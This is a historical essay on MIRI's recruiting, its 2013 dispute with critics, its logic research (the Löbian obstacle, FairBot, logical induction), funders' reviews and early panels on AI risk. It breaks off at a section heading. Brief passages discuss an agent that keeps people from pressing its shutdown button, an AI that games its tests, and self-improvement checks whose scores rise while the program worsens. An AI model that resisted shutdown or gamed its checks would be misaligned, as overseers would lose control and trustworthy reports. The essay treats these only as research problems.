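Muehlhauser thought MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years combined. He did not find this very surprising, because 2013 was the first year the institute had tried to publish such work, and he believed Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before then if unpublished ideas counted. He was less satisfied with recruiting, because the workshops had introduced many researchers to the problems but those researchers had then done less independent work than he had hoped.

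He offered several explanations. The participants were too junior, and more experienced people would know more of the related results and be better at choosing research tactics and writing papers. Senior researchers often complained that MIRI's writing was not formal enough, or that it would take more effort to understand than they were willing to spend. MIRI was also short of good expository writers, and had begun an experiment in which Yudkowsky wrote rough notes on a problem in a Facebook group and others turned them into readable posts.

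Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science who had attended the April workshop, thought the trouble went beyond formality. In a follow-up conversation summarised by MIRI (2014), he told Muehlhauser that "cultural distance" and "communication distance" put researchers off more than any gap in background knowledge. He would have started from badly engineered software and pointed to people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar argument, but that some people were not excited by it.

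Muehlhauser also found that the people who made the most progress were explicitly thinking about Friendly AI. Others could work all day on something that sounded very close and produce nothing useful. He still believed that outsiders could help without caring about Friendly AI, and he could find earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. Precise problems could still attract mathematicians, but if his finding was right, MIRI would usually have to persuade them of its purpose too, which it had hoped to avoid by choosing mathematics.

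### The introductory workshops and the summer fellows of 2015

After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, MIRI expected more interest from researchers than its team of three could handle. Soares described a "talent bottleneck", and MIRI ran six three-day introductory workshops between May and August to ease it. Three covered decision theory, two covered reasoning under logical uncertainty (assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted), and one covered how a system can trust a more capable successor. The format was similar to 2013's, with an introduction to the open problems followed by joint projects, but MIRI now had a written research agenda to teach from.

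Four MIRI researchers attended every workshop, and the lists include 40 different visitors. Five of them had attended MIRI's 2013 workshops, so 35 were new, as many people as had taken part in the whole 2013 series. Most spent only a long weekend with the staff, while many of the 2013 participants spent a week or more.

MIRI's summer fellows programme gave recruits more time than its workshops did. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR ran it for MIRI from 7 to 26 July 2015 to help mathematicians and computer scientists contribute to alignment research. The fullest description of the format is MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), which covers the following year, when the programme lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, took a two-day course in MIRI's research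 agenda, and then spent three days working on research together, much as at a workshop. The last three days were for forecasting practice, individual meetings with MIRI's researchers and planning later collaboration.

Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, wrote that these summer events had led directly to job offers to two "extremely promising" participants, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant is the better example of recruiting through workshops. He came to the May workshop from the University of California, Los Angeles, joined the staff in December, and later developed logical induction, MIRI's best-known mathematical result. Bárász had attended the first workshop in 2012 and three more after it, so MIRI already knew him before that summer. MIRI's *September 2015 newsletter* (2015) announced that both would start that year, but Bárász had still not joined by the following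 July.

MIRI also credited the 2015 fellows programme with one full-time and two part-time researchers. It did not name them, and the full-time researcher may be Garrabrant counted again, so these numbers cannot be added to Bourgon's two offers. The research team grew from three to six during 2015. Three of the four people MIRI hired that year had first come to a workshop in April 2013. Much of the year's growth therefore came from people MIRI had met two years earlier, and a record fundraiser let it pay more of them.

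The fellows programme outlasted the introductory workshops. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* advertised a fifth round for August 2019, still aimed at mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers.

### The argument of October 2013

Some of MIRI's allies had doubted from the start that it was recruiting the right people. On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser spent much of a day arguing about this with three of them: Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of GiveWell, who called the meeting; Steinhardt; and Dario Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript with a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted the summary, Yudkowsky replaced the parts that he thought stated his views poorly, and all five approved the result. The document is unusually good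 evidence of what each side believed, although the editing removed some private material.

Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI, such as Steinhardt's colleagues, and less with whichever academics happened to take an interest. He thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a hand-picked team, and needed a large field of brilliant academics, as string theory has. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the problem. Muehlhauser was puzzled by the charge that MIRI neglected academia, since engaging academics was a large part of his job. He suspected that they disagreed only about which academics to approach. He also raised the worry that public work on how to build a safe AI might help somebody build an unsafe one.

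Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic about academics in general. Karnofsky believed they mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it matters most, and that good ones would do well once they became interested in the problem for some other reason. Yudkowsky thought they also lacked several other things, and his main example was self-criticism. He said that people who design a cipher try hard to break it, but people who propose a design for a friendly AI almost never ask how it could fail.

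Amodei objected that this was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI. That subject barely existed and most people had thought about it only casually, so the examples could not show that academics lacked a general skill. Karnofsky added that a field can criticise ideas well even when its members are bad at criticising their own, and Steinhardt thought it unfair to judge newcomers by their proposals in their first hundred hours. Yudkowsky answered that he had no theory of why others failed and was only reporting what he saw. He did name one person, Fallenstein, who might be acquiring the skill after many weeks of work. MIRI hired Fallenstein a few months later.

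They also disagreed about how to hand a problem to outside researchers. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a clear description in English was enough, because academics know how to formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to make a problem so precise that it was already at least half solved before anyone outside could take it on. He therefore valued the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty that arises when a machine tries to prove that it can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He said it might turn out not to matter for real AI at all, but it was precise enough for people to start on, and he had few other problems like it.

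Near the end of the day, Yudkowsky tried out a new problem on Steinhardt, which was how to design an agent that pursues a goal but has no reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Steinhardt first treated this as a question about programs in general and suggested one that always halts when it receives a certain signal. Yudkowsky replied that an intelligent agent could obey that rule and still put its hand over the button. Steinhardt tried several more versions before he was satisfied that he understood, and then said that other problems had to come first. The exchange gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that a description in English is not enough, since a capable and willing computer scientist needed a long conversation to understand the problem. It also supports Steinhardt's view that the problem depended on assumptions about AI that many researchers did not share.

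The question of whom to recruit reflected a disagreement about how to make AI safe. If safety has to be part of a machine's design from the beginning, the field needs people who can work out that design in theory, but if engineers can add safety to whatever systems the industry builds, the field needs people who understand those systems.

Yudkowsky argued for the first view. A machine that rewrites itself can permanently damage its own goals with a single bad change. Testing cannot rule this out, because tests show only how a system behaves in conditions like the test conditions, and a superintelligent machine would face conditions no earlier version had met. He imagined an AI that makes people smile by making them happy, until it becomes powerful enough to produce smiles directly. It would have passed every test up to that point. Muehlhauser compared the task to writing autopilot software,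 where engineers choose a different architecture from the outset because they need guarantees.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. He trusted statistical methods to cope with changing conditions, and thought that a system as brittle as the one in Yudkowsky's example would break down long before it became superintelligent. Amodei similarly expected many potentially dangerous AIs to fail first because they misunderstood the world. Yudkowsky replied, in what was probably his best argument of the day, that bad predictions expose a machine's false beliefs, but nothing in the world corrects its bad goals, so an AI can become very competent without its goals improving. Karnofsky did not deny that the problem was hard, but he thought people should wait to solve it until they had better AI tools to help.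 Yudkowsky feared that by then there would be too little time.

Yudkowsky had suggested in passing that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing in the field. Steinhardt was right, as the leading AI systems are now large neural networks. Nobody designed them from the ground up to the standard of rigour that Yudkowsky wanted. Muehlhauser had half expected this. He said in the same conversation that the quickest route to general AI was probably some "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. The success of neural networks therefore counts heavily against MIRI's hope of influencing how people would build powerful AI, but much less against its reasons for thinking such AI dangerous.

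Steinhardt and Amodei also judged more accurately than Yudkowsky how hard it would be to build a machine that understands and answers questions in English. Yudkowsky thought that a powerful question-answering machine without goals would take fifty years longer to build than Friendly AI. He may still be right that it is hard to build one without goals, as companies now train their question-answering models to act as agents. Amodei called the difficulty of seeing what an AI is doing internally the "linchpin" of the whole disagreement, and researchers can still see this only in part.

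Karnofsky and Amodei had expected it to be fairly easy to win AI researchers' support, while Yudkowsky had said that it was hard. Fifteen months later Soares went to Puerto Rico prepared for objections and found a consensus forming quickly. MIRI then moved some way towards its critics' views. In 2016 it held a 22-day colloquium with FHI that drew over 50 people from 25 institutions, many of them academic AI researchers. Its workshop on specifying preferences was the most active. Steinhardt had told Yudkowsky in 2013 that he was much more excited about how a machine could learn what to value than about the Löbian obstacle.

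From August 2016 MIRI also ran four workshops for people with a background in machine learning. Some of the suggested problems came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Steinhardt and several colleagues had written that year. Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research, which was still mostly the mathematics that the earlier workshops had been set up to produce.

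In 2024 MIRI gave up the strategy it had adopted in 2013 and turned from technical research towards policy and public outreach. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) welcomed the change but wondered whether staff recruited for their technical skill could adapt to it. The institute still preferred to try people out before hiring them. In December 2025, *Announcing* (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for an eight-week fellowship with MIRI's governance team and said one of the main goals was to find full-time hires.

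## The mathematical problems given to recruits and how reviewers judged the results

Much of the work MIRI gave its recruits was about self-trust. An AI might rewrite its own program or build a more capable AI to replace it, and MIRI wanted to know how the AI could be sure that the result would still be safe. To turn this into mathematics, the researchers studied a simplified agent that does only what it can prove to be safe. Proof suited the purpose because logicians already knew a great deal about what can and cannot be proved.

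### The Löbian obstacle

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules, precise enough that a computer can check every step of a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers. Since programs and proofs can be written as numbers, Peano arithmetic can also express statements about what a program will do and about what Peano arithmetic itself can prove. Logicians write □A for the statement "there is a proof of A".

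Suppose an agent reasons in such a system and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, acting only when it has proved an action safe. The successor will be cleverer, so the agent cannot check its future actions one by one. It has to approve them all in advance, with an argument like this:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
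3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's program. For the second it needs □A → A ("if there is a proof of A, then A is true") for every statement A about safety. A person who trusts the axioms would accept this, but the agent cannot prove it. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system of this kind proves □A → A for some statement A, then it proves A. An agent that could prove □A → A for every statement A could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 = 1 and that any action is safe.

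Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves □A → A, and we add "A is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can prove that the original one has no proof of A, since such a proof would imply A. The original system has no proof of A exactly when adding "A is false" leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. "A is false" therefore contradicts the original axioms, so they prove A.

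Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the difficulty the "Löbian obstacle" in the paper Yudkowsky took to the April 2013 workshop. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that an agent of this kind can trust only a successor with a strictly weaker reasoning system than its own. Over many generations of self-improvement, the agents would be able to prove less and less.

The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) gave a more everyday example in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A machine is allowed to act after it proves some statement A, and to save time it builds an assistant to look for a proof in the same system. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine knows that A is provable (□A) but cannot infer A. It therefore has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

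Weaver showed that the problem remains in some cases even if the machine may act on a proof of □A ("A is provable") as well as on a proof of A. The machine might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without being able to prove either half. Both possibilities would justify acting, but the machine still could not act under this rule. Weaver instead replaced truth with a weaker notion, "assertible", meaning roughly that a statement has a perfect rational justification. He built a system that can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. It avoids contradiction because it has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible".

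According to MIRI, Weaver was a visitor who attended only the first day of a 2013 workshop. He finished the paper that December, with partial support from the US National Science Foundation. MIRI had hoped that precise problems would attract established mathematicians, and Weaver is a much better example of this than a famous mathematician who commented on a draft.

### Two programs that cooperate

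Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used it in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to solve a game theory problem that the April and September workshops had worked on. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When the players meet only once, the standard advice is to defect.

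In the version the paper studies, the players are computer programs, and each can read the other's code before choosing. Earlier researchers had found a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but it will defect against a program that differs by even a single character. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because the opponent may be simulating too, and then neither finishes.

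The paper's main program, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Peano arithmetic proves each of the following lines:

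1. □A → B, and □B → A. These are the two programs' definitions: each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This joins the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof of a joint statement can get a proof of each part from it.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from line 3 and then line 2.
5. A and B. Line 4 has the form □X → X, where X is "A and B", so by Löb's theorem the system proves X.

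There is therefore a proof that both programs cooperate, and each finds it and cooperates. Although mutual defection might seem just as consistent, they cooperate because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. By the same argument, two programs that defect only if they can prove the other will defect would both defect.

The argument does not depend on how the programs are written, so two FairBots in different programming languages still cooperate. A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but a version that checks every proof up to some large enough length behaves the same way. Vladimir Slepnev, an unpaid collaborator on the institute's decision-theory mailing list, had proved the central result first, in an unpublished draft.

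FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, whose axioms include the consistency of Peano arithmetic. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates. The researchers also looked for a sense in which one such program could be the best possible, but ran into several obstacles.

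Game theory researchers still draw on the result. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* discusses it as one of the main ways to make cooperation between programs robust, and cites later work on it by Critch, Stuart Russell (an AI researcher at Berkeley) and others. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot derivation in an appendix. For AI safety, the result shows that machines able to inspect each other could cooperate without having dealt with each other before and without an outside enforcer. However, this requires proving things about how the programs behave, which nobody can yet do in general for large neural networks.

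### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Participants in the November 2012 workshop had tried to loosen a related limit on what a system can express about itself. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a sentence amounting to "this sentence is false". Christiano proposed using probabilities instead of true and false. The group proved that one can assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences about those same probabilities, so that the system represents its own probabilities correctly to any finite precision.

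If a system gave the sentence "the probability of this sentence is less than one half" a probability below one half, it would be certain that it had done so, and hence that the sentence was true, so the probability would have to be 1. If it gave the sentence a probability above one half, it would be certain that the sentence was false, so the probability would have to be 0. That leaves exactly one half, and the system remains unsure whether the value is exactly one half or slightly less. The group proved that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but gave no practical way to compute it. MIRI saw this as a possible way around the Löbian obstacle, because an agent that is merely very confident in its successor does not need the proof that Löb's theorem rules out.

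At the end of 2014 MIRI set out its problems in a technical agenda, which later became known as "Agent Foundations". It divided the work of making advanced AI safe into designing agents whose reasoning people can rely on, specifying what those agents should value, and limiting the damage from mistakes in either. MIRI put most of its effort into the first part, which had four main topics:

- how an agent can model a world that contains the agent itself;
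- how it should decide when others can predict or copy its reasoning;
- how it should handle logical uncertainty, or doubt about unproved mathematical claims;
- how it can trust a successor cleverer than itself, which includes the Löbian obstacle.

MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, came from its work on logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot represent doubt about a distant digit of π. Yet a sensible reasoner who has not computed the digit would consider 3 and 5 equally likely. According to Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI first solved two halves of the problem separately. One method respected logical relations, so that two mutually exclusive claims never got probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns,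 such as the frequencies of digits. The simple versions of the two methods were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

"Logical Induction", which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016, describes a market where traders buy and sell shares in mathematical claims. A share pays one dollar if its claim turns out to be true, and its price serves as the claim's probability. The paper's algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders could profit from any pattern the prices ignored, so in the long run the prices reflect every pattern that a fast program could exploit. The market also comes to assign accurate probabilities to claims about its own prices, much as in the 2012 result, but here a computer can in principle calculate the probabilities.

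The calculation would take far too long, but MIRI was not looking for a practical algorithm. Soares compared the work to classical probability theory, which engineers use to design and analyse learning systems even though no system follows it exactly. Similarly, he expected a theory of abstract reasoning to help engineers understand how a powerful AI thinks. He doubted that people could make the system's reasoning reliable enough without that understanding.

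### Open Philanthropy's review

Few people outside MIRI could say whether this work was any good. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant, so it asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty and one was about self-trust. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) divided the four written papers among themselves to review, and Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

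Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk from AI compared with other research it could fund. Most reviewers found the papers "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After discussing the papers with the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would have done substantially more.

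The comparison became the best-known part of the review, but it covered only some of MIRI's work. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff, because the question was what another hire would add. This also excluded older work that Christiano might have helped to write, and a paper that Soares considered more likely to impress, in which Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein described agents that can learn to predict one another. Still, MIRI had chosen the papers as good examples of its recent work, and it had spent $1.65 million in 2015.

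The advisers knew the subject well but were not neutral. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued against MIRI's approach in October 2013, and Christiano had worked with MIRI since its first workshop, so they had partly formed their opinions of the agenda's relevance before they read the papers. Christiano, who had thought about the problem the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The outside professors had no apparent stake in the argument, so their reviews are better evidence of technical quality.

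Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, and said one could argue for any annual figure from nothing to $1.5 million. It thought its judgment might be wrong, and that MIRI had done a service by describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did. It also wanted the field to include people who asked how the standard approaches could fail. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had given to the review.

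### The verdict that MIRI had predicted

Before the papers went out for review, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would say, and Soares gave probabilities for each paper. The table compares his forecasts for the outside reviewers with their actual responses. The two papers on separate halves of logical uncertainty are *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*.

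| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* (logical relations) | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer liked the general area but not the particular problems, and another was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* (patterns) | 35% | 57% | 8% | One found gaps in the proofs, and another thought that the paper added very little |
| *Optimal Predictors* (an unfinished draft on approximate reasoning) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
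| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (self-trust in proof-checking software) | 25% | 65% | 10% | The reviewer found it technically impressive |

Soares was right about the general tone. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did question a main proof, but thought it could probably be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

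He was most mistaken about the paper on self-trust. In it, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented in software an approach to the Löbian obstacle that had made progress at the April 2013 workshop. The reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work, but pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried it on a realistic case of a program that updates itself. Soares replied that a follow-up project was making slow progress because the software needed development.

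MIRI had also said in advance that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. In an email before the review, Yudkowsky explained that he expected any technique people could really use in a safe AI to have a very simple core, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around", and expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems so clearly that people could see they were unsolved.

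He may have been right about how such research develops. But if outsiders can learn little from either impressive or unimpressive results, a funder has to rely on MIRI's own opinion of its work. Open Philanthropy recorded the prediction and said it saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond the long conversations it was already having. The reviews at least show that capable computer scientists read the papers and were not persuaded that the problems were worth their time, which mattered because MIRI was trying to recruit such people.

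### Why the grant grew in 2017

A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The average of $1.25 million a year was not far below the sum it had decided against in 2016. Open Philanthropy had expected to wait longer before reassessing MIRI, but changed its mind largely because of one new, very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer, whom it did not name, was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

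On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy had also made several other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. It now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reported that Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if other donors gave enough to keep its share from rising above half.

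A single favourable opinion helped to more than double MIRI's annual support from its largest funder, a year after twelve reviewers had mostly been unimpressed. The outside professors in 2016 had not seen logical induction, which MIRI considered its best result, and a funder betting on a small chance of a very large benefit has good reason to give weight to one excellent judge. Still, the reliance on one opinion shows how few qualified judges there were. Open Philanthropy later added $2,652,500 over two years in a supplementary grant, and $7,703,750 in 2020.

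### Whether the work helps if AI comes from deep learning

In 2016, the advisers had agreed most strongly that MIRI's agenda was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already objected that AI had begun to succeed by moving from logic to statistical learning. It added that an agent's proofs about the outside world can be no more reliable than the probabilities it starts from. Proof gives certainty about numbers, but an AI has to act on information from its sensors and memory.

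Soares wrote that practical advanced AI systems would "almost certainly" not be logic-based, and agreed with a reviewer that a system reasoning with probabilities would probably not face the Löbian obstacle in the same form. MIRI used logic because it was the best existing tool for making exact statements about what programs do. When an adviser objected that real agents would rely on rules of thumb, Soares answered that rules approximating a method that does not work would probably not work well either.

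Soares traced most of the disagreement to two other questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of its reasoning. He also thought basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first more easily than the advisers believed. One adviser's example of good research was a correction to a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimated how well things would go. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

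Events have contradicted his view on the second question. Companies made the leading AI systems of 2026 by training ever larger neural networks on ever more data, then further on human judgments and tasks with checkable answers. Neither logical induction nor anything else from the Agent Foundations agenda changed this approach. The advisers' forecast about usefulness has also been correct so far, since developers align these systems mostly through training and testing and do not rely on MIRI's theorems.

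The first question remains open. Developers have turned neural networks into useful assistants without the understanding that Soares thought necessary. This counts somewhat against his pessimism, but his claim was about systems more intelligent than people. If the lack of understanding leads to a disaster, he will have been right about the danger, but that would not show that MIRI's mathematics was the remedy.

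The problem of self-trust has reappeared in deep learning. AI agents built on language models now write code and propose changes to their own components, and an automated check often decides whether to accept a change. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no such check can always give an answer while approving every real improvement and rejecting everything else. For any check, there is a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check approves it and well if the check rejects it.

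Moser and colleagues also consider a check that requires a proof of improvement, much as MIRI's simplified agent does. It never approves a bad change, but it must reject infinitely many good ones. Testing with a time limit avoids the self-reference problem, but a program's score can rise while the program gets worse. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, but the program can solve only five of the ten tasks, even without a time limit.

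These are worst cases and do not show that any existing system is broken. The theorems also do not apply to a check that consults a person. They do suggest that MIRI had picked a real problem that arises for neural networks as well as for machines that prove theorems. They are much weaker evidence that MIRI's answers were useful. The paper cites the work on the Löbian obstacle as related research, but its proofs use a theorem about self-referring programs that logicians knew long before MIRI existed.

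### What MIRI and the agent foundations researchers did next

MIRI added a machine-learning agenda in 2016, and from 2017 it put much of its effort into new research that it kept private. At the end of 2020 it announced that the private work had not succeeded well enough to remain its main effort. By then, *Embedded Agency* (2019) had given the older programme a new introduction. It attributes the programme's problems to the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, while standard theories treat the agent as standing outside it. A real agent is made of parts that can change, and its model of the world has to fit inside the world.

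MIRI made a much larger change in 2024, when it turned to policy and public outreach. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

A small amount of agent foundations research continues. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once the agents can reason about themselves. It proposes two replacements that avoid the problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport returned to the question of when an agent would choose to keep its own properties as it changes in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities, but he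 did not show that such agents would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues sketched some first results of this kind for agents that choose whatever they expect to turn out best.

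## The 2009 Asilomar panel and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference

MIRI's mathematics won over few established AI researchers, yet in January 2015 many of the best-known people in AI signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". In 2009, a panel of leading researchers had considered whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and had mostly doubted it. Both chairs of that panel were on the organising committee of the 2015 conference behind the letter, so the involvement of new people cannot fully explain the shift in opinion.

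### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of AAAI, the main scientific society for AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He wanted partly to answer people outside the field. In *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (The New York Times, 2009), he said AI researchers would eventually have to make some kind of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and the public's worries about intelligent machines. He thought some technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture.

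AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panellists, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, leading figures in machine learning and robotics. None came from the Singularity Institute or FHI. The panellists talked by email and phone for several months, and 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The meeting was private, and some attendees first spoke about it publicly in July.

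The place had a history. In 1975 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, the new technique of moving genes between organisms. They had already halted certain experiments, and the meeting led to guidelines under which the work could go on. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they shared the biologists' aim of social responsibility and hoped to produce an equally crisp report. The likeness ended there, in their view. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and needed to act urgently, whereas AI had progressed gradually, and its own researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. (They also admitted that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting".)

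One of the panel's three subgroups studied the pace of AI and the possible loss of control. Its members read earlier work on the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that computers will one day design computers more intelligent than themselves. The chairs reported overall scepticism about such an explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control.

The sceptics still wanted more research on how to understand and verify everything a complex computer system might do, so that it would surprise people less often. Some panellists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely its different versions were. The subgroup also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely. These recommendations fit together badly, because the panel was ready to reassure people about an event that some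 of its members thought nobody had properly defined. Horvitz and Selman proposed sharing the reasons for scientists' comfort but did not give those reasons.

Another subgroup looked at shorter-term problems, and its work has aged better. It recommended research on privacy, on systems that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty, and on smooth transfers of control between machines and people. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learns about its victims over a long period and then secretly acts against them, though the chairs knew of no such attack at the time. The remaining subgroup dealt with ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly and unforeseen decision, and how people are affected when a machine appears to care about them.

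Horvitz and Selman published an interim report in August 2009, and it is still the version that researchers cite. The New York Times covered the panel under a headline about scientists worrying that machines would outsmart people, although the scientists in the story generally discounted the idea. Mitchell, one of the panellists, told the paper that he had arrived very optimistic about AI and left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that companies and others were collecting on people's lives.

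### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz decided that the panel's questions were too large for a single study. Early in 2014 he proposed that Stanford University host a hundred-year programme, and the university accepted that June. A standing committee with rotating members runs it and recruits a new study panel every five years to assess how AI is affecting people and society. The programme was designed to run this long so that later panels could check what earlier ones had expected.

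In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) suggested 18 topics, including loss of control of AI systems. He asked whether such outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would make them less likely. He treated the subject as more open than the 2009 report had. But he also expected that delays in putting useful AI to work would continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced, and he worried that fear of losing control might slow valuable research. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", he wrote, and a study could do that by showing that the feared outcome was infeasible.

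The third report came out in November 2026. According to *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the report concludes that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". It also names cybersecurity as a major area of risk, because people can abuse AI and because powerful systems might themselves cause harm. Sheila McIlraith, who was at Asilomar in 2009, now chairs the standing committee, according to AI100. The programme that grew out of the sceptical panel has moved a long way from advising scientists to reassure the public, although none of this endorses the idea of an intelligence explosion.

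### Three days in San Juan

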